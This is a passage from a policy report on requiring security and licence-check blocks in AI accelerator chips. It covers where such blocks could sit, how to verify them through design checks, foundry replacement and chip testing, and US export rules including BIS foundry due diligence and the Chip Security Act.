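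For this to work, the accelerator would have to refuse unencrypted traffic, which the standard permits. It would also have to cut the link completely, because slowing it would achieve almost nothing. An accelerator training on 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at four bytes each, takes in 40 kilobytes per second, while a 16-lane fifth-generation PCIe link carries about 63 gigabytes per second. Even at a thousandth of its normal speed, the link would carry about 1,500 times what the job needs. A complete cut might also fail if the chip can take its data from a neighboring chip or a network port.

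The memory interface is a better place to stop a chip. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of external memory, 1,600 times the capacity of its 50-megabyte main cache, so work on large models depends constantly on the external memory. Freezing the whole memory controller would erase that memory by stopping the refresh signals that preserve the data. The vendor that designs the controller could instead block only reads and writes and keep the refresh signals running.

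They could also slow the chip's external memory. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second from it. When the chip runs a model with 70 gigabytes of weights for one user, it has to read all the weights for every token, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second. At 1% of normal memory speed, it would produce one token roughly every two seconds. Serving many users at once lets each read of the weights produce a token for every user, but the chip would still be nearly useless. Restoring its speed would take only a new licence.

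| Core carrying the block | What stops without permission | What could continue | Route for licence messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe controller | Commands and data from the server | A job already on the chip, if other ports supply data | The existing mailbox |
| Memory interface | Nearly all work on large models | Small jobs that fit in on-chip memory | New wires to another part of the chip |
| Accelerator-to-accelerator link | Training and running models across many chips | Work that fits on one chip | A neighboring chip, or new wires |

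A security block in the links between accelerators would suit a rule about cluster size. Each chip could authenticate its neighbors and refuse to connect to any not on a signed list, which would obstruct large unauthorized clusters without affecting small users. The block could therefore enforce a limit on the number of connected chips as well as report that number.

In all these designs the weak point is again the permit signal, which an engineer can permanently set to "on" if the block sits in the controller's source code. The vendor could avoid this by placing the entire licence check inside the physical layer's finished layout. The compact signature circuit from Petrie's off-switch design would occupy only about 0.0004 square millimeters at the H100's density. To bypass the check, the customer would have to alter geometry it did not design, in one of the chip's most delicate analog circuits.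 The vendor would still need to lock the test modes that let the factory run the interface before any licence exists.

No vendor appears to sell such a core. A vendor that did would have to persuade customers to accept a circuit that could cut off their chips' memory by mistake. Because customers can switch vendors, making the core a default would require either several vendors to act together or a standard that required it. PCIe's standards body could in principle make authentication compulsory, but its members include the chip designers who would have to comply.

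### Royalty reports, audits and termination

A vendor that can't prevent changes to its circuit can forbid them by contract. Arm's agreements generally require customers to report data on the chips they ship and allow Arm to audit their records. A vendor could also require customers to state in their royalty reports how many chips contain a working block.

Arm says in its filing that audits are expensive and slow, that a customer may dispute the result, and that royalty figures can be hard to verify even after an audit. A false statement about a security block would be harder to catch than an unpaid royalty, because hidden shipments leave a mismatch with the foundry's invoices, while a chip with a disabled block costs the same and appears in the books like any other. Arm also says that its contracts are harder to enforce in some countries outside the United Kingdom, the United States and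 the European Union, which is where an exporter would most want to enforce them.

Synopsys may gain a similar reporting tool. Kundojjala and colleagues write that the company is trying to move its core business from flat fees toward royalties, partly because hyperscalers want custom designs. Royalties would give Synopsys regular counts of the chips that contain its cores.

Besides auditing a licensee, a vendor can threaten to end its licence. Arm's dispute with Qualcomm is the best public evidence of what happens when a vendor does this. In 2021, Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up designing processors under its own Arm licence. Arm sued in 2022, arguing that Nuvia's licence could not pass to a new owner without Arm's consent. It also demanded that Qualcomm scrap the designs, according to RCR Wireless News' *‘Full and final judgment’ reached in Qualcomm vs. Arm case* (2025). In October 2024,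 while that case was still open, Arm moved to terminate Qualcomm's own architecture licence.

In December 2024 a Delaware jury rejected Arm's claim that Qualcomm had breached its licence, but could not agree on whether Nuvia had. In September 2025 the judge dismissed the remaining claim and refused a new trial. Arm said it would appeal.

Qualcomm had meanwhile sued Arm, alleging that Arm had withheld the compliance kit and software patches Qualcomm needed to check its processors, and had leaked the termination notice to the press. On October 13, 2026, a jury found that Arm had breached the architecture licence and interfered in Qualcomm's relationship with Meta (Kass 2026, *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*). The jury awarded Qualcomm $2 and sided with Arm on four other claims. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*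 could not confirm which contract terms the jury had relied on. Engadget's *Qualcomm wins lawsuit against Arm but will only receive two bucks*, citing Reuters, reports that Arm breached the licence by withholding patches and tools.

The award was small, but the judge still had a larger question to decide in early November. Qualcomm says its contract lets it stop paying royalties for five years after such a breach, which could cost Arm hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Arm argues that the clause is unenforceable.

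Arm's threat to terminate Qualcomm's licence became part of the case against Arm, and so did its compliance kit, the obvious tool for insisting on a new feature. A vendor that wanted to enforce a security block would therefore need a contract that clearly allowed it to withhold test materials from a customer who left out the block. Existing licences can also delay a new requirement for years. Qualcomm's licence runs from 2013 to 2033, according to *Arm'ın Qualcomm'dan istediği lisans ücreti belli oldu* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, and Arm could hardly add a compulsory block to it halfway through.

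The next opportunity to require the block is the Armv10 license, whose terms Arm and Qualcomm are also disputing. Qualcomm's lawyer said Arm's proposed fees could reach 15 times the current level. Fifteen times today's cap of $1.88 per processor would be $28.20, although Arm has not published its actual price. Arm says the 2013 terms no longer fit the market, and it rejected Qualcomm's upfront offer of $250 million in late 2024. A licensee would probably ask for something in return for accepting a compulsory block.

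The dispute was about money and ownership, so it is only indirect evidence about security blocks. Courts might well treat a supplier more favorably if a law required the condition. Without such a law, Arm would risk a lot of income. Its top five customers, including its Chinese affiliate and its majority owner SoftBank, provided about 57% of its $4.92 billion revenue in the year to March 2026, an average of some $560 million each.

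### RISC-V, in-house designs and other vendors

RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone may implement without a licence, so no licence contract can require every user to include the security block. Firms such as SiFive and Andes sell finished RISC-V cores and could include the block in them, but a customer that didn't want it could design its own core and run the same software.

Changing instruction sets is hard for a phone or a server, which must run programs written by thousands of other companies. It is much easier for the small processors that manage an accelerator, because the accelerator's designer writes their firmware. NVIDIA said at a RISC-V conference in October 2024 that each of its chips contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores of its own design, and that it expected to ship about a billion cores that year. Meta's MTIA accelerators also use RISC-V cores. A default block in Arm's small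 processors would therefore miss NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips.

An accelerator designer that leaves Arm can still have a well-reviewed root of trust, because Caliptra and OpenTitan both use RISC-V processors, which need no Arm licence. This helps a government that wants roots of trust in general, but not one that hopes to use Arm to get them.

Interface cores are harder to replace. Their physical layers need specialist analog engineers, test chips and a new version for every manufacturing process, so smaller chip designers will nearly always buy them. The largest designers have a choice. NVIDIA developed its own interconnect, NVLink, and Google's partner Broadcom is a leading designer of high-speed links. NVIDIA and Google together account for most of the AI computing power shipped, so the customers a vendor most needs to reach are also the best able to do without its cores.

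Arm acknowledges in its annual report that its move into selling chips could lead customers to choose other architectures, develop their own, withhold their product plans or sue. A compulsory security block could provoke the same responses. Asianet Newsable's *ARM-QCOM Lawsuit* reports that large technology firms are already looking at open architectures, and that US and South Korean competition authorities are investigating Arm.

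### Microsoft's Pluton

Microsoft got one security block into the chips of several competing companies without licensing them a processor. Pluton is a security processor that Microsoft first developed for its Xbox One. In November 2020, Microsoft announced that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm would build Pluton into their PC processors, with Microsoft supplying firmware updates through Windows. Microsoft buys few PC processors, but nearly every PC maker needs Windows, so the chip companies had good reason to cooperate.

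The first PCs with Pluton, built on AMD processors, arrived in 2022. Lenovo shipped its business laptops with the feature switched off, and Dell said that Pluton did not fit its approach to security. Two years later, Microsoft required PCs with its new Copilot+ label to have Pluton switched on. The block took about two years to reach the silicon and nearly four to become a working default in one class of product. PC makers that had turned down Pluton when it was optional accepted it once they needed it to sell Copilot+ PCs.

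Cloud companies could use similar leverage over the data-center hardware they buy. In 2026 Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle formed a group within the Open Compute Project to write an open specification for a security module inside each server, with a first draft planned for around October. The module would store encryption keys and prove to outsiders that a workload was intact. If the cloud companies also specified a licence check in the accelerators they order, interface vendors would have a common design to supply and a guaranteed market for it. But the companies are writing the current specification to protect their own keys and their customers' data, and they have no comparable commercial reason to ask for a block that would let a government stop chips they have paid for.

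## Checking that the finished chip contains a working block

A government or cloud company that asks for a security block needs a way to confirm that the chips it receives contain one that works. Finding the block on the chip proves little, because a designer who holds the source code can include the whole block but leave it disconnected from the circuits it should control. For example, the designer can connect the input that should receive the block's permit signal to the power supply instead, so that it always reads 1. The block would still take up its area, hold its secret key and sign statements, but the chip would keep computing after its licence ran out. The block could also still answer location checks, so disconnection matters mainly for usage licences and metering.

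A missing block is the easiest fault to find, and a disconnected one is harder. A connected but weakened block is the hardest, because it behaves correctly until someone uses a flaw the designer left in it. For instance, it might accept a second signing key or refill its usage allowance on a hidden command.

### Proving the connections in the design files

Formal connectivity checking tests for disconnection most directly. The program takes the RTL or the netlist and a table of intended connections, which lists each connection's start point, end point and the conditions under which it must hold. It then proves that each connection holds or gives a case where it fails. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all sell such programs. Engineers use them mainly to confirm the wiring between cores. The biggest chips now have about 500 cores, Charlie Janac of the chip-interconnect company Arteris says in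 Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Requirements And Penalties Grow For Chipmakers*.

For a usage licence, the table would need at least two statements:

allowance = 0 ⇒ permit = 0

permit = 0 ⇒ clock(i) is off, for every listed circuit i

Together, the statements prove that an empty allowance stops all the listed circuits. If the designer has wired the far end of the permit signal to the power supply, the second statement fails, and the program shows a case in which permit is 0 and the clock still runs.

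The proof covers only the circuits listed in the table, and a designer could leave out some of the computing circuits, as with automatic insertion. A designer could also add a debug signal that overrides permit, then tell the program to assume that debug is always 0. The proof would be correct but would not apply to a chip in debug mode. Someone other than the designer therefore has to write the table and approve the assumptions.

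The reviewer also needs to know that the checked file is the one that becomes the chip. Equivalence and layout checkers can show that each version of the design matches the next, but if the designer runs them and sends only the reports, the reviewer has to trust the designer. To run them independently, the reviewer would need the RTL, the netlist, the layout and the scripts, which are nearly everything a chip company keeps secret.

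EDA vendors are poorly placed to be that reviewer because they normally don't see their customers' designs. Customers run the software on their own computers or on cloud machines they control, and a vendor's support staff might get a small extract when something goes wrong. A vendor could write a good checker and never learn whether a particular chip passed. Most checks therefore depend on a foundry, which receives the layout, or on a laboratory, which receives whatever the designer or a regulator submits.

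### What a foundry can check

Foundry rule checks at sign-off mostly cover geometry, such as the width of wires, the gaps between them and the amount of metal in each area. A few rules require a structure to be present, such as the seal ring, a wall of metal around the edge of the die that keeps out cracks and moisture. A foundry could require a security block in the same way if the block had a fixed layout for the checking software to search for. A block that the customer receives as source code has no fixed layout, because place-and-route software arranges its gates differently in each chip design.

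Even an exact match would not show what the wires around the block do. The foundry could rebuild a netlist from the shapes, as layout checkers already do, but for a large accelerator the result would be tens of billions of transistors with no explanation of their purpose. Its staff might follow the permit wire out of the block, but they would then have the same difficulty as a design tool in telling which circuits matter.

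Foundries also look for identification tags, which IP vendors use to track royalties. A tag is a text label that the vendor adds to its core's layout, on a layer the foundry does not print. It usually gives the vendor's name, the product and its version. When a customer submits a layout, the foundry's software lists the tags, and the foundry can tell each vendor how many wafers contain its cores. The vendor compares those numbers with the customer's royalty reports. The Virtual Socket Interface Alliance, a former industry group, published a standard format for the tags.

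A foundry could easily search for a security block's tag, but the tag is only text, and a designer who wanted to cheat could paste it onto an empty rectangle. A more reliable method is to compute a hash of all the shapes inside the core and compare it with the vendor's hash. Like the search for a fixed pattern, this works only for cores that arrive as finished layouts. It also checks only the inside of the core, so a block that isn't connected to the rest of the chip would pass.

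The foundry has the most control when it adds the vendor's layout itself. Some vendors never give customers the real layout of a core, only an outline showing its size and the positions of its connection points, and a model of its timing. The customer places the outline on the chip and runs wires to it. After tape-out, the foundry replaces the outline with the real layout, received directly from the vendor, and repeats the final rule checks on the combined file before making the masks.

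A security block delivered this way would certainly be on the chip, and the customer could not have edited its interior. But the customer would still draw the wires to it and could leave its permit output unconnected. The vendor could prevent this by placing the licence check inside a core the chip needs, such as the memory interface. This combination would give more assurance than any other check a foundry could run, but only if the foundry is willing to do the replacement.

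### Certification by a laboratory

Independent laboratories look for weaknesses that a foundry cannot see. They typically receive design documents, some or all of the source code and sample chips, and then attack the samples. Marc Witteman of Keysight, which tests device security, traces the practice to payment cards. Evaluations under EMVCo, which Europay, Mastercard and Visa set up, start with the chip, then add the operating system and then the payment applications. Witteman says other industries are now copying this layered model.

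An IP vendor could use the same approach to certify a security block once. Each chip designer would then have to certify only how its chip connects to the block. This would save less work than it seems to, because a reluctant designer would cheat in the connections.

Existing schemes also assume that the manufacturer wants a secure product. The manufacturer usually hires the laboratory and chooses what to submit, and the laboratory tests whether an outsider could break in. It has little reason to check whether the manufacturer left a way in for itself or its customers. A governance scheme would have to tell laboratories to treat the designer as a possible attacker. The laboratories would also need to sample chips on sale, since a designer can change a chip's wiring layers after the tests and keep the same product name.

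Newer requirements have the same focus. OCP SAFE, which Google and Microsoft are promoting through the Open Compute Project, covers the origin and code quality of firmware releases. This would help if firmware can switch off the block, but not if the designer has disconnected it in silicon. From December 11, 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will ban products that do not comply, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of revenue, whichever is greater. Maarten Bron, also of Keysight, told Semiconductor Engineering that the EU still had to publish the detailed testing requirements. The act is meant to protect users from intruders, whereas a usage licence has to withstand the user's own attempts to bypass it.

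The cost would burden small designers most. Scott Best of Rambus says in the same article that only a large organization can afford 5 to 10 people to follow all the standards and keep its products certified. Such a team would be a minor expense for NVIDIA but a significant one for a start-up accelerator company.

### Testing the finished chip

A challenge-and-response test needs no design files at all. A tester who has the chip, the manufacturer's certificates and the cooperation of the authority that issues licences could proceed as follows:

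1. Send the block a nonce and check the signature it returns, which shows that the block is present and holds a genuine key.
2. Run a standard AI job with a valid licence and record the speed.
3. Let the licence expire and run the same job again.
4. Send an old licence, then one with an altered signature, and confirm that the chip rejects both.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps in every test and debug mode the chip has.

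If the job continues in the third step, the block is disconnected or controls the wrong circuits. The chip fails the test whether the designer tied the signal to 1 or connected the block to the video decoder. This makes the test the best defense against a disconnected block, as long as the block is supposed to stop the chip. The test is much less informative about a meter, because the tester can compare its readings only with jobs of known size.

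One chip is enough to expose a fault in the circuit, because every chip from the same masks has the same wiring. Faults in fuses or firmware can differ from chip to chip, so the tester needs a sample. If a fraction f of the chips is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of chips are faulty, testing a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are faulty, the tester needs 299 chips for the same chance. Both samples are small compared with the number of chips in a large data center, but each test interrupts paying work.

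Testing finds crude weaknesses but misses carefully hidden ones. Suppose a block's random number generator can produce only a million different nonces, which would let an owner reuse old licences. A tester will probably have seen a repeat after 1,200 nonces, and almost certainly after 10,000. But if the designer has built in a secret 64-bit command that refills the allowance, trying every command at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Only a review of the source code or the netlist is likely to find such a command, and the reviewer would have to confirm that the finished chip matches those files.

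The following table compares the six checks. "Fixed layout" means that the block arrives as a finished layout and not as source code.

| Check | Who would run it | Absent block | Disconnected block | Connected but weakened block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal connectivity check | The designer, or a reviewer with the design files | Catches it | Catches it, if the table lists the right circuits | Catches only flaws that someone thought to describe |
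| Foundry rule check | The foundry | Catches it, for a fixed layout | Misses it | Misses it |
| Layout tag | The foundry, which reports to the vendor | Catches it, unless the designer copied the tag | Misses it | Misses it, unless a hash shows that someone edited the core |
| Replacement of the outline | The foundry, with the vendor's files | Catches it | Misses it, unless the block is inside a core the chip needs | Prevents edits to the core, but not false signals from outside |
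| Certification | An independent laboratory | Catches it | Catches it, if the laboratory tests the whole chip | Catches many flaws, though perhaps not a deliberate one |
| Challenge-and-response test | Anyone with the chip and test licences | Catches it | Catches it, if the block should stop the chip | Catches crude flaws |

No single check reliably covers all three faults. The most practical pair is probably replacement by the foundry, with the block inside a core the chip needs, and tests on chips bought at random. Neither requires the designer to show its source code to a competitor or a government. A vendor could still weaken its own block, so an independent reviewer would have to check each version of the vendor's design once.

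### What the November 2026 export rule checks

US export rules already make foundries check their customers' chips, though not for security circuits. In January 2025 BIS told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process was a controlled data-center AI chip. The rule gave them three ways to rebut this presumption. The chip's designer could be one that the US government had approved or that counted as authorized. The foundry could package the chip itself outside China and other restricted countries and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or an approved packaging company could do the same. From 2027, the transistor limit was to be higher for products without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

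The foundry can work out a product's transistor count without knowing what the circuits do, by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimeter. At 100 million per square millimeter, roughly the density of NVIDIA's H100, a product reaches 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimeters.

In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for choosing such simple measures. Contracts could prohibit foundries from analyzing confidential material such as a design file, and judging a chip's performance from that file can be difficult in any case. A foundry that cannot easily determine a chip's speed from its layout would find it even harder to determine whether a permit signal controls the right multipliers.

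An interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026 narrows the ways to rebut the presumption. The foundry's own attestation and the approved packager's no longer apply to some designers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These are designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and other countries for which advanced AI chips need a US licence. Those countries now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For these designers, the outcome depends on whether they are approved or authorized. A further provision requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packager ships a controlled data-center chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized.

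Press accounts have made the change sound broader than it is. The presumption dates from January 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes the new rules as extending the controls to all chips made at 16 nanometers or below. According to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule reduces the routes for designers in countries that face a licence requirement.

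An approved designer is a company that a US government committee has vetted and put on a public list. The first list had 33 names, including NVIDIA, Alphabet, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The first four of these companies account for about 97% of the AI computing power in the shipment figures used earlier, so the rule puts little new pressure on the companies that supply nearly all of that computing power.

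An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, has no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to give the foundry information that the foundry passes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based elsewhere, notably in Israel, cannot qualify and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Authorized status is temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants may count as authorized for 180 days.

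Both categories depend on who the designer is and what it declares. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748* requires applicants for approval to describe their ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips they expect to make with their performance, and accept visits by US officials. Under the bureau's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* (2025), foundries report names, addresses, product names and quantities for authorized designers every quarter, along with a customer-vetting form. Unresolved warning signs on the form include a freight forwarder as the final destination or a customer that seems to be overpaying. Neither document mentions a root of trust, attestation or any other security circuit. An approved designer could therefore ship an accelerator with no security block, or with a disconnected one, and still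 meet these requirements.

The rule has moved the foundries away from technical checks. TSMC could previously examine the computing power of certain Chinese designs to decide whether they fell outside the controls, but it can no longer do so for affected customers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said TSMC had ordered affected work at 16 nanometers and below to stop unless the customer obtained a US licence. Chinese designers would generally have to use older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders through overseas subsidiaries.

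Other reports agree that TSMC held back some shipments but differ on which customers were affected. The Financial Times reported that both TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance, and a source told Nikkei that smartphone and self-driving chips were among those affected. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules and did not comment on market rumors. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that Tom's Hardware did not say how many shipments TSMC held or for how long.

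If the reports are right, a foundry will stop orders within days when a US rule makes it responsible for them. No EDA or IP vendor has shown such immediate leverage over a chip designer. BIS could try to use that leverage by adding another condition to the presumption, so that a foundry had to attest that a chip contained an approved security block. A condition about what the block controls would run into the problem BIS described in 2025. A foundry could more easily attest that it had replaced the outline with a vendor's genuine layout, because it would know that from its own records.

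## Legal powers that could impose the requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to make foundries vet their customers, and the same rules cover sales of chip design software abroad. Most of its powers over that software can only stop a sale, though one or two could influence what the customer puts in its chip. Nearly all of them depend on an export, so they have little effect on an American company that designs a chip in California with American software.

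### How export rules reach design software

BIS gives each controlled item a classification number, which determines where exporting it requires a licence. Much EDA software falls under 3D991, and the related technical know-how under 3E991. These classifications normally require a licence only for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and for military buyers in China and some other countries.

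In August 2022 BIS added a stricter category, 3D006, for software used to design chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. The category covers software specially designed to turn RTL into a finished layout for such chips, or to optimize their power or timing. TSMC uses these transistors in its 2-nanometer process, so the control will matter more as accelerator designers move to that process. Both categories restrict where a vendor may send its software, but neither covers what the customer designs with it.

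The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control some goods made abroad with American software or technology. Suppose a Taiwanese company designs an accelerator with Synopsys tools and TSMC manufactures it. Since October 2022 BIS has been able to require a licence before that chip goes to China, and 3D991 software is among the tools that bring the chip under the rule. BIS could therefore refuse a licence for any such chip without a security block. The duty would fall on whoever exports the chip, not on the software vendor.

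BIS can also act without a public rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for particular exports. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* explains that ignoring a letter is treated like violating any other licence requirement, but that the letter binds only the company that receives it. A letter can cover particular buyers or a whole country. An April 2025 letter restricted NVIDIA's exports of its H20 chip to China and other arms-embargoed countries, and the May 2025 letters to the three EDA firms also covered all of China.

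Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* describes a penalty for trying to get around a BIS letter. In September 2020 BIS told the equipment maker Applied Materials that it needed a licence to sell to SMIC, China's largest foundry. The company moved final production of some machines to South Korea and argued that they were now foreign products. BIS replied that they were still American, because production began in the United States and almost all the parts added abroad came from US shipments. The company paid about $252 million, the legal maximum. The case concerned machines, but BIS could make a similar argument against an EDA vendor that finished a version of its software without the security block at a foreign subsidiary.

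Licence conditions are the closest existing law comes to requiring a feature. BIS could license an EDA sale on condition that the customer uses the program only for accelerators with an approved block, though it is not known to have done so. The condition would apply only to sales that need a licence, and a designer in South Korea or Israel seldom needs one for 3D991 software. To reach these designers, BIS would have to extend the licence requirement to their countries and then exempt customers who accept the block.

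| Instrument | Could it put a block in the customer's chip? |
|---|---|
| 3D991 and 3E991 | No, they only restrict a sale |
| 3D006 (gate-all-around tools) | No, it only restricts a sale, though in more countries |
| Foreign direct product rule | Indirectly, if BIS refuses to license chips that lack the block |
| "Is informed" letter | No, it adds a licence requirement for one company |
| Licence condition | Yes, in principle, for foreign customers who need a licence |

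### Licence keys, updates and support

EDA customers rent their software, so a vendor keeps sending them keys and new releases long after the first sale. BIS set out how it treats such deliveries in a settlement with Lambda Research, a US maker of optical design software, which it announced on October 2, 2026. The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) describes the case. Lambda's products had, or BIS believed they had, the lightest classification, EAR99, which covers ordinary commercial goods. But two of its customers, Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and the Chinese chip equipment maker SiCarrier, were on BIS's Entity List of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods.

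BIS alleged 66 violations. Five were shipments of dongles, USB devices that unlock the software, and six were yearly support subscriptions. Another 47 were automatic updates to Huawei Japan, each of which BIS counted as a separate export. Seven were updates to SiCarrier, which had bought its licences before BIS listed it in December 2024. The last was a sale to a Chinese university laboratory without the required signed statement from the buyer.

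BIS treated the dongles as "access information" because they released the software to the customer. An EDA vendor's licence file does the same job, so BIS would probably treat a renewal key the same way. It could then require an export licence, with conditions, each time a foreign customer renewed. Lambda settled, so no court has tested this reading. BIS suspended the $2 million penalty and will waive it after a year if the company complies. It also made staff training and an internal audit conditions of Lambda's export privileges, so conditions can require action as well as forbid it.

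The same reasoning creates a problem for including the security block by default. A software release that adds the block is also an update, so a vendor could not send it to a listed company such as Huawei without a licence. The companies that worry BIS most would keep their old copies, which lack the block.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Negotiators in Congress had not released the final wording of the Chip Security Act by December 4, 2026. The most detailed recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered in June.

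The June text covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that BIS already controls under numbers such as 3A090 and 4A090. It leaves out network switches, central processors, and products not designed or marketed for data centers. Arm's new server processor would therefore probably fall outside it.

Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the product to a country under a US arms embargo or to another country the department names. It can be hardware, firmware, software or a periodic inspection of the customer's site. Regular attestations (statements by a company, not signatures from a chip) that all the chips are accounted for would also qualify, if they come from a US-based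 company that keeps secure control of the chips. An exporter could therefore comply without adding any new circuit to the chip.

The act would also limit Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, which rules out a block that nobody has built yet. If the president signs the act in late December 2026 and these deadlines don't change, Commerce must report to Congress by July 2027, propose rules by September and finish them by the end of the year. It would then assess possible improvements by the end of 2028, and could require them up to two years later.

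The department could waive the requirements only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

Several clauses limit what Commerce must do. The duties do not apply to a foundry unless it designed the chip, and nothing in the text "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism for chips inside the United States. Commerce may still be free to require these under other powers, and a neighboring clause preserves its other enforcement authority. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting an earlier version,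 therefore overstates the limit when it concludes that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A chipmaker facing such a requirement would argue that Congress had made its wishes clear, but it might struggle to get a ruling because the act would borrow a provision that exempts export control decisions from most ordinary court review.

The act would mainly bind exporters. It does not name EDA or IP vendors, but Commerce could demand information for its records from "any person involved in the design" of an exported product, which might include them. If so, Commerce could ask Synopsys or Arm what a security core in a particular chip does, but it could not use this power to make them supply one. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) classes the duty to provide information as a mandate on companies that need no licence. It does not count the security mechanisms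 as a mandate, because nobody is entitled to an export licence. The same reasoning would apply to a security block that BIS required as a licence condition.

### How the bill changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on May 8, 2025, was stricter about the chip itself. A July 2025 House draft added on-site audits to the definition of a mechanism. By August, the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* had extended the deadline from 180 days to a year and replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by", so the safeguard no longer had to be part of the product.

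The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on March 26, 2026. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback. As CBO describes that version, exporters could use audits, legal attestations or location trackers, so the looser approach had survived the committee. The June text shows how far the bill had moved in thirteen months:

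| Point | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Location verification on each exported chip | Any mechanism that can reliably reveal diversion |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Later, stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Topics for further study | Include workload checks and ways to alter smuggled chips | Neither topic named |
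| Who must supply information | Licence holders | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale or transfer |
| Waiver | None | On competitiveness and security grounds |

Only one change widened the government's reach, and it concerns information. The others favored the companies that would have to comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips. NVIDIA did not confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes of location checks already exist on NVIDIA's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control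 battleground* also reports a successful demonstration, which used the chips' existing identity verification. These reports weaken the claim that the method is untested, but they do not show how it would perform across thousands of sites with uncooperative owners.

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the act would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill with two other chip bills. By November that version contained all three, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026), though the Trump administration had not endorsed them. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. As of December 4, both chambers still had to pass the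 defence bill and the president had to sign it.

The non-binding opening statements of the MATCH Act, one of the companion bills, count chip design software among the strengths of the United States and its allies (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). But press accounts describe the bill's restrictions as aimed at chipmaking equipment.

Foster has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before it connects. Such licences would be close to the usage licences described earlier, which the June text does not direct Commerce to impose.

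### NVIDIA's requirement for customers abroad

NVIDIA now requires some cloud companies abroad to run Fleet Intelligence, software that will verify which chips they hold and where, for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. For comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

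NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA set the requirement itself, so the company could narrow or drop it unless Commerce adopts it as a rule. Under the June text, such monitoring software could count as a chip security mechanism if Commerce judged it reliable enough. NVIDIA might then comply with the act mainly by extending a product it already has.

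### What a law aimed at the suppliers would need

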